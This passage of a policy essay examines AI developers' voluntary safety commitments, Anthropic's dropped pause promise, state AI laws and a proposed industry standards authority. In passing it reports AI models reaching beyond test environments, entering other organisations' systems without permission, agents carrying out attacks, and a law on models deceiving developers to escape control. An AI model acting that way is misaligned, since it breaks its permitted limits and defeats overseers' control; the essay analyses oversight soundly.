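Companies did best on promises that required little of them or helped them sell, such as reporting on a model's abilities, which also advertises it. Every company got the point for joining a forum because they all belonged to the same government-run consortium, but Wang and colleagues could not tell whether its members shared information about risks there. Companies averaged 92% on the highest-scoring promise, labelling AI-made sound and pictures, but half of them had no model that made either and got the points automatically. This added about 13 percentage points to those companies' overall scores.

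Companies scored worst on the security of model weights. Eleven scored zero on all three items, and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but the scores it reports for individual companies support the lower figure.) This is surprising, because a developer has a strong financial reason to stop thieves from copying its most valuable product. The most likely explanation is that companies protect their weights but say little about how. They had not promised to publish such details, and some of those details would help an attacker. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, and the company may still have had good security. But for each of the three items, at least one company had published evidence, so the others could probably have revealed more without much danger.

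The study also cannot show that the pledges changed anything. The researchers' automated search went back to the start of 2023, so companies could apparently get credit for work they did before they signed. Nobody scored similar companies that had not signed. Because the method counts documents, a company could also raise its score by publishing a description of something it had always done.

Broader ratings have not been much better. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group behind the 2023 pause letter, published an expert panel's grades for eight developers. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest overall grade, a C+, and no developer got more than a D for its plans to keep control of AI more capable than people. The institute chose the questions, and a panel less worried about losing control of AI might have weighted them differently.

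### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Companies had revised their promises under competitive pressure before. After employees protested in 2018, Google said it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Wildeford reports that Google withdrew this promise in early 2025, citing competition and a more complicated international situation. Anthropic's change a year later affected safety frameworks more directly, because many other companies had copied Anthropic's framework.

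Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally consisted of if-then rules. For example, if a model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards in place before going further. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the safeguards were not ready, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

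The rules did influence the company's work. In May 2025 Anthropic activated a stricter level of safeguards, ASL-3, which included programs that check users' questions and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) says the need to comply pushed it to make these programs more accurate. But in May 2025 it also narrowed the security requirements for that level to exclude theft by skilled insiders. It explained in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that few employees could steal a model, whereas a trick that got past the safeguards could spread to many users. That may be right, but the company loosened a standard at about the time it had to meet it, and no outsider had to agree.

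On 24 February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it no longer says or implies that it will pause. The policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still commits to the ASL-3 safeguards, but protection against theft by a hostile state's hackers, previously a commitment for more capable models, is now a recommendation for the whole industry.

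Anthropic's main reason was that the danger depends on every developer. If a careful company stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace of development, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic also thought that one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, so it was hard to persuade others to act.

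Williams and Freund add that the old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because admitting it could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. In place of the old promise, Anthropic now publishes a list of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. The reports also cover models used only inside the company if Anthropic judges that they add significant risk.

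Critics accept some of this reasoning but doubt that the replacements are strong enough. Williams and Freund were mostly negative about the change at first but became more positive as they studied it. They think it is better to drop a promise openly than to keep one that the company would break. But they note that Anthropic had let people believe the promise was firmer than it was, and that the company still largely assesses its own work. Outside review of a risk report is compulsory only in narrow circumstances. They also point out that if competition is the problem, Anthropic ought to campaign harder for regulation. It has since campaigned more, including through Amodei's November proposals for legislation.

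The new policy is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic signed. Anthropic would break them if it followed its rivals in going ahead with a model whose risks it could not control.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's promise to pause was conditional from the start. The original policy let the company loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, widened this exception considerably. Anthropic could then lower its safeguards if any other developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection.

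Other companies have similar clauses. OpenAI said in its April 2025 framework that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risk had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind has said that its use of its framework may depend on whether others adopt similar rules, because one developer's precautions do less good if the rest take none.

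A conditional promise can make cooperation easier. In the invented industry of ten firms, a firm that skips safety work while the other nine do it pays 12.2 a year instead of 18.2. But if each firm promises to take care only as long as all the others do, a firm that cheats will soon be in an industry where nobody takes care and will pay 41 a year, so it would do better to keep its promise. This requires firms to be able to see what their rivals are doing, and a single careless firm releases all the others from their promises.

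Version 3.0 has both of these weaknesses. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it promises to delay its own until it can make a strong case for safety. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors can make such a case, it promises to delay, if necessary, to match their safeguards. Neither promise applies in the situation that worried Anthropic most, when several companies are closely matched and at least one is careless. Anthropic also expects that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

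Whether a careless rival is a good excuse depends on the danger. Anthropic's argument is strongest for deliberate misuse, because a terrorist who can get help from one company's model gains little from a second, just as a buyer of dangerous DNA needs only one supplier that does not screen orders.

The argument is much weaker for accidents, such as a model that breaks out of a test, because each careless developer adds to the total risk. If ten developers each have a 1% chance of a serious accident in a year, the chance of at least one is about 9.6%. If one developer cuts its own risk to 0.2%, the total falls to about 8.8%, a small improvement that doesn't depend on the other nine. A clause that lets a company relax all its safeguards because of a rival doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of danger.

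### Why the DNA rules are a poor precedent

Biologists also loosened their own rules, but only after experts agreed in 1977 that the hazard was smaller than they had feared. By contrast, Anthropic said in February 2026 that it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, because its models passed most of its quick tests of biological knowledge. It loosened its policy because of what it had learned about its competitors, the government and the limits of its own tests.

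The procedures also differed. NIH consulted the public before it loosened its rules. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board. The company does not have to publish the new text until the day it takes effect. Anthropic lists three further versions between April and the end of May 2026. NIH also came to revise its rules often, so frequent changes are not necessarily a bad sign, but outsiders could propose changes to NIH's rules and read the reasons for each decision.

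AI developers may never get the kind of answer the biologists got. The biologists were testing a strain of *E. coli* that stayed the same while they studied it. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out how much its models would help someone doing biological work. The results were ambiguous, and Anthropic says that stronger models are available by the time such studies finish. If developers wait for conclusive evidence before they relax a safeguard, they may have to keep it indefinitely, which is one reason to let someone other than the developer decide when the evidence is good enough.

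### The four tests

Adoption is the easiest test to assess. Nearly all the leading American developers have signed at least one set of commitments, and at least 12 companies have published frameworks. But the signatories keep changing, and only five of the 16 companies that made the 2023 pledges signed the 2026 accord. Adoption is also much lower among developers of open-weight models.

Outsiders can only partly check whether AI developers keep their commitments. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, direct access to their models, which is better evidence than a company's description of its own tests. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 is also good evidence, because the company was following its own framework. Anthropic delayed its models in November, nine months after dropping its promise to pause, so a company's promises can be a poor guide to what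 it will do. The auditors hired under the accord could make compliance much easier to judge, but only if the companies let them publish their findings.

There is no good measure yet of whether harm has fallen. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases of its models getting into other organisations' systems without permission, and that OpenAI and Meta have disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. These near misses are common enough to count, but a company that looks harder for them will report more. Researchers would need to compare incident rates rather than totals, and to know how much testing each company did and how closely it watched for incidents.

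The hardest question is whether other companies would have acted differently without Anthropic's example. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks within months of Anthropic's, and some companies later installed similar filters against biological weapons. Anthropic credits its policy with encouraging this. Several governments have since written the idea into law, and the Frontier Model Forum has published technical reports on how to put frameworks into practice. But other companies might have done much the same anyway, because they faced the same risks and worried governments.

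The accord allows a better test, because Microsoft and Amazon develop AI models but did not sign it. Researchers could compare changes in the two companies' testing and security over the next two years with changes at the six signatories. Two companies make a very small comparison group, and new state laws will affect some companies in both groups, so only a large difference would be convincing. Somebody would also have to record what all eight companies do now, before the first auditors start work.

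## Deciding when government should take over the rules

Comparing the accord's signatories with Microsoft and Amazon would take about two years. Three American states and the European Union have decided not to wait, and have passed laws that make parts of the companies' voluntary frameworks mandatory. A government that takes over too early may lock a bad rule into law, while one that waits too long leaves the public dependent on promises that companies can drop. Governments also influence self-regulation before they act, because firms often write their own rules for fear of a law. Those rules may then convince people that no law is needed.

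### What the threat of a law can do

In *Industry self-regulation*, Gunningham and Rees (1997) argued that scholars had dismissed self-regulation too early, partly because they neglected how an industry behaves as a group and responds to outside pressure. Later researchers have tried to measure that response. In *Designing Self- and Co-Regulation Initiatives*, McEntaggart, Etienne and Uddin (2019) reviewed about 100 sources for the British government, including a 2008 study by Adrienne Héritier and Sandra Eckert that covered the PVC and paper industries. Companies were more willing to regulate themselves when they thought government might otherwise do it, and the prospect of government regulation did more than damaging publicity to make their rules strict. But closer government control did not seem to improve the results.

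The review also describes research by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel on American plants covered by the Clean Air Act. Plants were better at keeping their promises to police themselves when officials watched them closely, but explicit threats made no detectable difference. A threat may therefore be enough to start a scheme but not to make its members follow the rules, which fits the history of Responsible Care.

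The threat of government regulation failed to reform British pub companies. Large companies owned many pubs and leased them to landlords, who complained of unfair terms. The government gave the companies a deadline to regulate themselves, but they profited from the terms they were supposed to change. They missed the deadline because they were slow to revise their codes and had no effective penalty for firms that refused to comply. After they failed a second time, the government brought in a statutory code in 2016. Egg producers, who needed customers to trust their eggs, did much better without an explicit threat. After public alarm about salmonella in 1998 reduced sales, they began vaccinating hens and paying for independent audits, and salmonella fell sharply.

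### How a voluntary rule can hold off a law

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a strict law would cost an industry 100 and has a 60% chance of passing. If a voluntary programme costs 15 and lowers that chance to 30%, the industry's expected cost, including the programme, falls from 60 to 45. The programme saves the industry money even if it prevents no harm.

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested whether people respond as this calculation assumes. Its experiments measured how voters, environmental activists and government officials reacted to voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

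That last result is a problem for anyone designing a scheme, because full coverage removes the free riders but also does most to persuade people that a law is unnecessary. The experiments measured opinions, however, not what legislatures later did. Other experiments have found that a company's announcement can increase support for a law, depending on people's politics. People may take an announcement as a sign that the problem is under control, or that it is serious and the remedy affordable.

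A delay can be harmful even if a law eventually passes. Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, modelled a contest between firms, activists and a regulator over time. In their model, self-regulation saved the government administrative costs but led to delays. Those savings are more likely to outweigh the delay when the harm is small and reversible. In AI, several generations of models could be released during a two-year delay.

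AI companies' promises have not stopped states from legislating, and if anything, the companies' frameworks gave lawmakers a model. The federal evidence is more worrying, because Trump signed a voluntary accord while Congress was still debating what a binding law should contain.

### Three fields whose rules changed hands

The physicists' secrecy scheme of 1940 became a much harsher system. The Army took over most of the work during the war, and in 1946 the Atomic Energy Act put it under a civilian commission. Gregory Breit's committee had let physicists publish anything it did not hold back, but the Act made information about atomic weapons and the production of nuclear fuel secret until the commission released it. The Act set a maximum penalty of death for passing on this information in order to injure the United States.

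The law bound people who had never agreed to Breit's scheme, and it lasted after the wartime sense of emergency had faded. But it also stopped the sharing of nuclear information with Britain, which had helped to develop the bomb, and it banned private ownership of reactors until Congress changed the rules in 1954. It could not recover secrets that spies had already taken, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. In 1979 the government sued to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

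The government never fully took over the rules for recombinant DNA research. In 1977 Senator Edward Kennedy proposed an independent national commission to regulate the research. Scientists lobbied against the bill, new evidence made the danger look smaller, and Kennedy dropped it that autumn. A milder House bill died the following year. The guidelines remained a condition of federal funding, so the National Institutes of Health could relax them in 1978 without asking Congress. But this also meant that private companies had no national duty to comply. Scientists also failed to get a federal law that would override local rules such as those in Cambridge. In 1986 the government divided biotechnology products among existing agencies, which regulated them under laws already in force.

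Control of internet names moved in the opposite direction, away from government. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a Californian non-profit founded in 1998, manages the central list of endings such as .com and .uk. It originally did so under a contract with the US Commerce Department, whose staff checked that each change to the list had followed the proper procedure. In 2014 the department said it would give up this role, provided no other government or intergovernmental body took it over. Engineers, companies, governments and campaigners spent two years agreeing on new safeguards, including powers to remove ICANN's directors and reject its budget. The contract ended on 1 October 2016.

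The change weakened other governments' complaint that one country supervised a worldwide system. It also removed the department's power to give the work to somebody else if ICANN performed badly. Some public control survived through ordinary state law. In 2020 a private equity firm tried to buy the organisation that runs .org, which many charities use. California's attorney general urged ICANN to refuse its consent, and ICANN refused two weeks later.

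Congress took control of nuclear secrecy away from scientists within a year of Hiroshima, but it left the rules for biologists to a funding agency when evidence about the risks was reassuring. Both decisions made sense given how dangerous each subject appeared, though the arrangement for biology was much easier to correct than the one for nuclear secrecy.

### Private rules under public supervision

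The American stockbroking industry does much of its own regulation, but the government can overrule it. A 1938 law let brokers' associations regulate their members under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The present body, FINRA, was formed by a merger in 2007 and has more than 3,000 member firms. It inspects them and can fine, suspend or expel a firm or an individual broker. A member can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. The SEC approves new rules and can change existing ones or remove FINRA's officers.

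Compulsory membership makes expulsion a serious punishment. A brokerage expelled from FINRA generally has to stop dealing with the public, whereas a chemical company expelled from Responsible Care could have kept making chemicals. FINRA can also impose large fines. In 2021 it ordered the trading company Robinhood to pay about $70 million in fines and compensation over outages, misleading information and other failures.

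Critics doubt that a body can be independent of the industry that funds it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares such a body to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated. FINRA's board must have more public members than industry members. But public members can also have conflicts of interest, and as those conflicts change, the board may focus less on what the public needs.

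SEC supervision has not always corrected FINRA's mistakes. A review FINRA commissioned in 2009 found that it had received credible warnings about the financier Allen Stanford several years before the government exposed his $7 billion fraud, but its staff thought the investments were outside their authority. The SEC had also received warnings and acted too late to protect investors.

A constitutional dispute could make such bodies slower to act. In November 2024, a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC reviewed the decision. The court thought a private body probably could not put a company out of business without government review. A similar body for AI, which some developers want, might therefore need a public authority that can review urgent orders within days.

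### Laws that turn AI frameworks into duties

The American laws let companies write most of their own safety rules but make it an offence to fail to publish any or to break them. The European law sets broader duties, and its code of practice gives companies one way to meet them.

| Law | Main dates | What it requires | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A published framework that the company must follow; reports of serious incidents, usually within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
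| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | A published framework; incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | A few duties from January 2027, most from January 2028 | A published framework, incident reports within 72 hours and a yearly independent audit | $3 million |
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025; power to fine since August 2026 | Assessment and reduction of serious risks from the most capable models | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

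California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and the state's attorney general enforces it (Morrison Foerster (2025)). A large developer must implement its framework as well as publish it (CalMatters' digest), and can be fined for failing to follow it (analysis by the California Legislature). By contrast, a developer that ignored its framework in 2023 risked only embarrassment.

The penalty is small, though. The three state laws reserve their heaviest duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million, or about $1.4 million a day. California's maximum fine for one violation is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest of these companies. In the EU, a developer with revenue of $20 billion could be fined $600 million. California lawmakers reduced the state's maximum from $10 million late in the debate, according to another California Legislature analysis. They also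 narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm, so regulators will not learn of some near misses that could have helped them judge whether the rules work.

Illinois went further on checking compliance. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026) describes the subjects each framework must cover, including the company's internal use of its models. Auditors will check yearly whether the company complied, and the company must publish a redacted summary. The company must also report when a model, outside a test, deceives its developer to escape control, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) notes that a ban on materially false statements about compliance starts a year before the audits.

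The bill passed the Illinois House 110–0, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic. TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards (Schweikert, 2026, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*). As with Responsible Care's certification, a company may also pass an audit by complying fully with a framework that does little good.

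Laws of this kind may also encourage companies to make vague promises. A company that promises to stop training at a stated threshold and then carries on has broken the law in California, but almost anything would comply with a promise to "consider appropriate measures". Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. It gave other reasons, and there is no evidence that the law caused the change. Legislators who want firm commitments will still have to write some of them into the law.

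The EU relies on a code of practice that can change faster than the AI Act itself. Independent experts drafted the code after consulting companies and campaigners. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that refuses still has to show that it meets the Act in some other way. Meta declined to sign, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

The state laws already have national effects. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) points out that they cover any large developer whose models are available in those states. On the day the Illinois House voted, OpenAI published a new framework designed to match all three laws. But Congress could replace the state laws with something weaker, and Mondaq's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Trump administration strongly opposes state regulation of AI developers.

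### Is it capture when a company asks for a law?

Dario Amodei's proposals of November 2026 go well beyond the state laws. Besides compulsory risk assessments and testing, Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies, and he wants government to be able to block dangerous training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, who advises Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that Amodei's company, Anthropic, would gain from rules it had helped to design.

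The suspicion is reasonable, since large companies can afford compliance staff and small ones often can't. But some of the proposals would hurt the leading companies most. If freely downloadable models are about four months behind, a wait of 60 to 90 days could use up half to three quarters of that lead, and an American law would not slow Chinese developers. A company seeking protection from competitors would be unlikely to propose such a wait on its own.

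Whether a law favours established companies will depend more on its details than on the motive behind it. A revenue threshold like the one in the state laws would spare most newcomers the heaviest duties. A licence that every developer needed before training would help established companies much more, especially if their former employees decided who received one. California State Assembly records show that Anthropic supported SB 53, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. This division suggests that technology companies did not all expect to benefit from the law, though it does not rule out capture.

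### Ball's competing private regulators

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that government authorise and oversee several private regulators instead of writing the rules itself. Developers could opt in by choosing a regulator, which would certify that they met a higher standard of care than the law normally requires. In return, they would be protected from lawsuits over harm that users cause by misusing their models. Developers that did not join would remain subject to ordinary law.

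Ball favors competing private regulators mainly because nobody yet knows the right rules. Competing regulators could try different tests and enforcement methods, while a single agency might make the same mistake everywhere. Ball also wants rules to apply to companies rather than models. A threshold set by computing power soon covers ordinary products as the technology improves, and it can miss a powerful model built in a new way. Regulating the whole company would also cover its security and its internal use of AI. A private regulator could also pass safety information between rivals, who might break antitrust law if they shared it directly.

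Competition between regulators could start a race to the bottom, however, because a developer choosing between two certificates that give the same legal protection has a reason to take the one that is easier to get. Ball includes safeguards against this, but the evidence on private inspectors shows why they would have to be strong. McEntaggart and colleagues cite a review by Short and Toffel, which found that inspectors are more lenient when they face more competition and when the firms they inspect pay them directly.

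The reward may also be too small or too large. A developer that expects to lose $5 million a year to misuse claims will not join if meeting the standard costs $50 million. If it expects to lose billions, it will join, but people harmed by a user may then have nobody who can afford to compensate them. The protection would not cover accidents in which a model acts without a user's instruction, so developers would still have a financial reason to prevent those.

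Unlike FINRA, Ball's regulators would have no power over a company that did not join. Developers of open-weight models would find it especially hard to join, because they have little control over how people use their models. Ball accepts that no system will control all AI development and aims for a "modicum of order" among the leading companies.

### Signs that a rule is ready for law, and signs of obstruction

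A voluntary rule is a good candidate for law when most leading firms already follow it and careless firms save money by ignoring it. DNA screening now meets both conditions. Publishing a safety framework probably met them by 2025, which may be why California could pass SB 53 a year after its governor vetoed a stricter bill.

Another good sign is when firms ask for enforcement as well as a law. DNA makers have asked for audits and penalties, and OpenAI and Anthropic supported Illinois's audits. Outsiders must also be able to recognise a breach. Anyone can see whether a company has published a framework, and investigators can find out whether it reported an incident on time. Proving that it had tested a model well enough would be much harder.

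Government can take over the rules before experts have settled every technical question, provided that somebody can revise the rules as experts learn more. A rigid law can last a long time, as the one on nuclear secrecy did, so it helps to revise rules often, as biologists did with their guidelines. In California, a state department must review some of SB 53's definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. Legislators could instead write the duties to test, report and admit auditors into law, and let a public authority update the methods.

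The clearest sign that self-regulation is blocking a law is that an industry keeps missing deadlines and getting another chance. Another sign is that it cites its voluntary programme as a reason not to legislate but keeps the results secret. It is also suspicious when companies support a national law mainly because it would cancel stricter state ones, or when they weaken their own rules soon after the threat of legislation fades.

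The White House accord will provide some early evidence. If its signatories meet their deadlines of December 2026 and January 2027 and let their auditors publish, lawmakers can copy rules that have already been tested. If the signatories miss the deadlines and the White House only sets new ones, Congress will be in much the same position as the British government with the pub companies.

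## Judging the proposed standards authority for frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, three signatories of the White House accord, are also planning a permanent body to set their industry's safety standards, which they reportedly intend to call the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would be the AI industry's closest equivalent yet to INPO, the nuclear operators' institute, and the companies can still change its design.

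### From a government-backed plan to a private one

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body modelled on FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes a body that AI companies would pay for and the government would back, with independent experts holding most of the board seats. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. Hassabis also wanted leading developers to vet key staff and spend enough on safety research, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action*. The Decoder's *Deepmind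 CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* reports that the body could also coordinate a slowdown.

The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the idea within a day or so. Amodei had argued in June for a stronger body, a federal agency with the legal power to block unsafe models.

The government was considering a similar body. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for one that would answer to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC has explicit authority to oversee self-regulatory organisations. Fortune (2026) calls it the only federal agency that does, but the federal energy regulator supervises one for the electricity grid. Thomas also says the SEC lacks the expertise to test a model for cyber or biological threats.

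The White House drafted an executive order. The plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, according to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. Officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards with one another first. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working together, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027.

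The companies do not appear to have launched the authority by early December, so websites that describe it as already operating may be wrong. The Information described only a plan, with a tentative name.

The authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, spell out how developers should carry out their existing promises, and certify auditors. 李 reports that the companies had not decided whether the authority would test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some testing, but some members of the working group doubted that it had enough resources. Membership was also unsettled. The planners did not expect to evaluate Meta or many open-weight developers at first, but might do so if their models became capable enough. Stan adds that nobody had set out what enforcement powers the authority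 would have.

The proposed authority would fill a gap in the White House accord by certifying auditors, but the accord's signatories will probably have chosen their auditors before the authority can certify any.

### Evaluators who work inside the companies

Amodei's proposal of September 2026 would give teams from independent organisations such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, "ongoing, employee-like access" to each developer. The teams would check whether the company followed its own safety rules, report incidents and study both how it trained its models and the finished products. He cites a precedent in banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that evaluators can check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts". According to Amodei,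 evaluators had started work at Anthropic by November.

Permanent evaluators could notice things that visiting inspectors miss. At Peach Bottom, engineers who worked alongside the operators caught them sleeping, but INPO's teams did not. Evaluators inside an AI company could also see a model during training, before any release testing.

One weakness of the banking comparison is that bank supervisors work for a public authority that can give a bank orders, whereas an AI evaluator is there because the company agreed to it. A company that disliked a finding could decline to renew the arrangement. The evaluators' ties could also be a problem. 李 reports that the planners have considered METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, as scientific advisers to the new authority. The planners had not approached everyone on their list. If Barnes took the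 post, the authority would need a rule to keep her out of decisions about certifying METR.

### An AI version of the nuclear institute

David Victor, a professor of public policy at the University of California, San Diego, argued in the Los Angeles Times that AI companies should copy INPO, whose advisory board he sits on. He thinks Amodei's evaluators would do a similar job to INPO's inspectors but lack the necessary independence. He doubts that AI companies would, like utilities, lend key engineers to inspect their rivals, so he proposes hiring full-time staff at competitive salaries. He would also start with a few big companies operating in the United States and expand later.

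Victor distinguishes two jobs of regulation: learning about new risks and punishing firms that break binding rules. He credits INPO with doing the first well. But Philadelphia Electric had ignored INPO's findings for more than two years when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) closed its plant, so learning about risks may depend on somebody else punishing violations. Victor acknowledges this difficulty, writing that government seems to have lost the ability to intervene credibly in AI, and concludes that the companies will have to build the institute themselves.

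Akhil Bhardwaj, who studies disasters at the University of Bath, makes a similar proposal in Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. Developers would evaluate each other's models before release, agree on limits for certain abilities and let independent auditors check compliance. Bhardwaj emphasizes government more than Victor does, and says private coordination works only inside a wider system of public authority. He admits that nuclear material is easier to count than algorithms.

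Bhardwaj calls AI companies "hostages of one another", much as INPO's founders described the utilities, but he uses the phrase for two different pressures. The first is that a disaster at one company could discredit them all, which gives each company a reason to restrain its rivals. The second is a race, in which one company's recklessness pushes the others to follow. The utilities of 1979 mostly faced the first pressure, but AI developers face both.

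### Scoring the older schemes and the AI proposal

Six conditions explain much of why some older schemes could correct their members and others could not. In the table, 0 means a condition is mostly missing, 1 means it is partly met, and 2 means it is clearly met. The DNA scores describe the industry before the new federal screening policy takes full effect in October 2027.

| Condition | Nuclear plants | Web certificates | DNA synthesis | Internet routing | AI proposal |
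|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared loss | 2: another accident could have closed every reactor | 1: a failure hurts browser users everywhere, but rival authorities gain customers | 1: an attack would discredit all suppliers, but none has happened | 0: the loss falls mainly on the network whose traffic goes astray | 1 |
| Few and known members | 2: every reactor owner needs a licence | 2: browser makers list every authority they accept | 1: a few large suppliers and many small ones | 0: roughly 70,000 networks | 1 |
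| Agreed and measurable hazards | 2: operators can count shutdowns and near misses | 2: anyone can search the logs for false certificates | 1: experts agree on known pathogens but less on unfamiliar sequences | 2: anyone can compare routes with signed records | 0 |
| Inspectors with real access | 2: teams watch operators at work | 1: the logs are public, but most of an authority's work is not | 0: outsiders have had to place test orders | 1: outsiders can measure some failures, but members report on their own filters | 1 |
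| A gatekeeper able to punish | 1: the insurer can raise premiums but cannot close a plant | 2: a browser maker can end an authority's business | 1: large buyers influence only their own suppliers | 1: big carriers reject many false routes | 0 |
| A credible backstop regulator | 2: the NRC can close plants | 0: browser makers act without one | 0: federal guidance to suppliers has been voluntary | 0: the main US proposal would only require reports | 1 |

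The AI proposal gets a 1 for shared loss because the July attacks by OpenAI's agents led to calls to regulate the whole industry. Amodei wrote that every developer should act as if the incident had happened to it. But developers compete for the same customers, so one company can also profit from another's accident.

Only a few companies train the most capable models, which makes broad membership easier to achieve. The proposal still scores only 1 because its three founders do not include every leading developer, and open-weight developers are close behind.

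The score for hazards is 0. Developers broadly agree on which abilities to worry about but cannot measure them reliably. The Council on Foreign Relations says there is no settled science of testing frontier models. Tests become inadequate as models improve, published results often omit their uncertainty, and a certificate soon goes out of date when the product keeps changing.

Inspection gets a 1 because evaluators at Anthropic already have some access and OpenAI has promised the same. The gatekeeper score is 0 because no cloud provider, insurer or major customer is known to have agreed to enforce the authority's rules.

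The backstop is harder to score, but a 1 seems fair. The government can stop a model, as the Commerce Department showed when it used export controls to force Anthropic to disable Fable 5 after its release. However, Thomas describes this intervention as improvised, and officials lifted the restrictions after informal negotiations. The state laws have small fines, and the authority has no formal link to any of these powers.

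The totals are 11 for nuclear plants, 8 for certificates and 4 each for DNA, routing and the AI proposal. They give only a rough picture, because there is no reason to think the six conditions matter equally. Routing scores 4, yet most routes now have signed records, because signing takes little effort. Anyone scoring the older schemes also knows how they turned out, and may be more inclined to judge the conditions met where a scheme succeeded.

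The last two rows are more informative than the totals. The nuclear and certificate schemes are the ones that disciplined a large, stubborn member, Philadelphia Electric and Symantec respectively. Each scores a 2 for either its gatekeeper or its backstop. This suggests that one strong source of punishment can make up for the lack of the other, but the AI proposal is strong in neither.

### The disputed scores

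Trout, who studied nuclear insurance, would probably give the nuclear industry a 2 for its gatekeeper, because a utility would struggle to operate without its insurer.

The AI scores are more uncertain. Bhardwaj's argument would justify a 2 for shared loss, but Victor doubts that any incident so far is serious enough to produce effective self-regulation. Victor's view that a few companies can control most of the frontier market would support a 2 for membership. Hassabis expects good tests to emerge, which might justify a 1 for hazards. Inspection could get a 2 for evaluators who have the same access as employees, or a 0 because each company decides whom to admit. The Fable 5 episode could justify a 2 for the backstop, while Victor's doubts about government could justify a 0.

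The AI proposal would score between 1 and 9 out of 12, depending on how favourably each criterion is read. Its gatekeeper score is 0 even on the most favourable reading, and will stay 0 until someone with the power to refuse developers something they need agrees to use that power.

### Would it shut out smaller companies?

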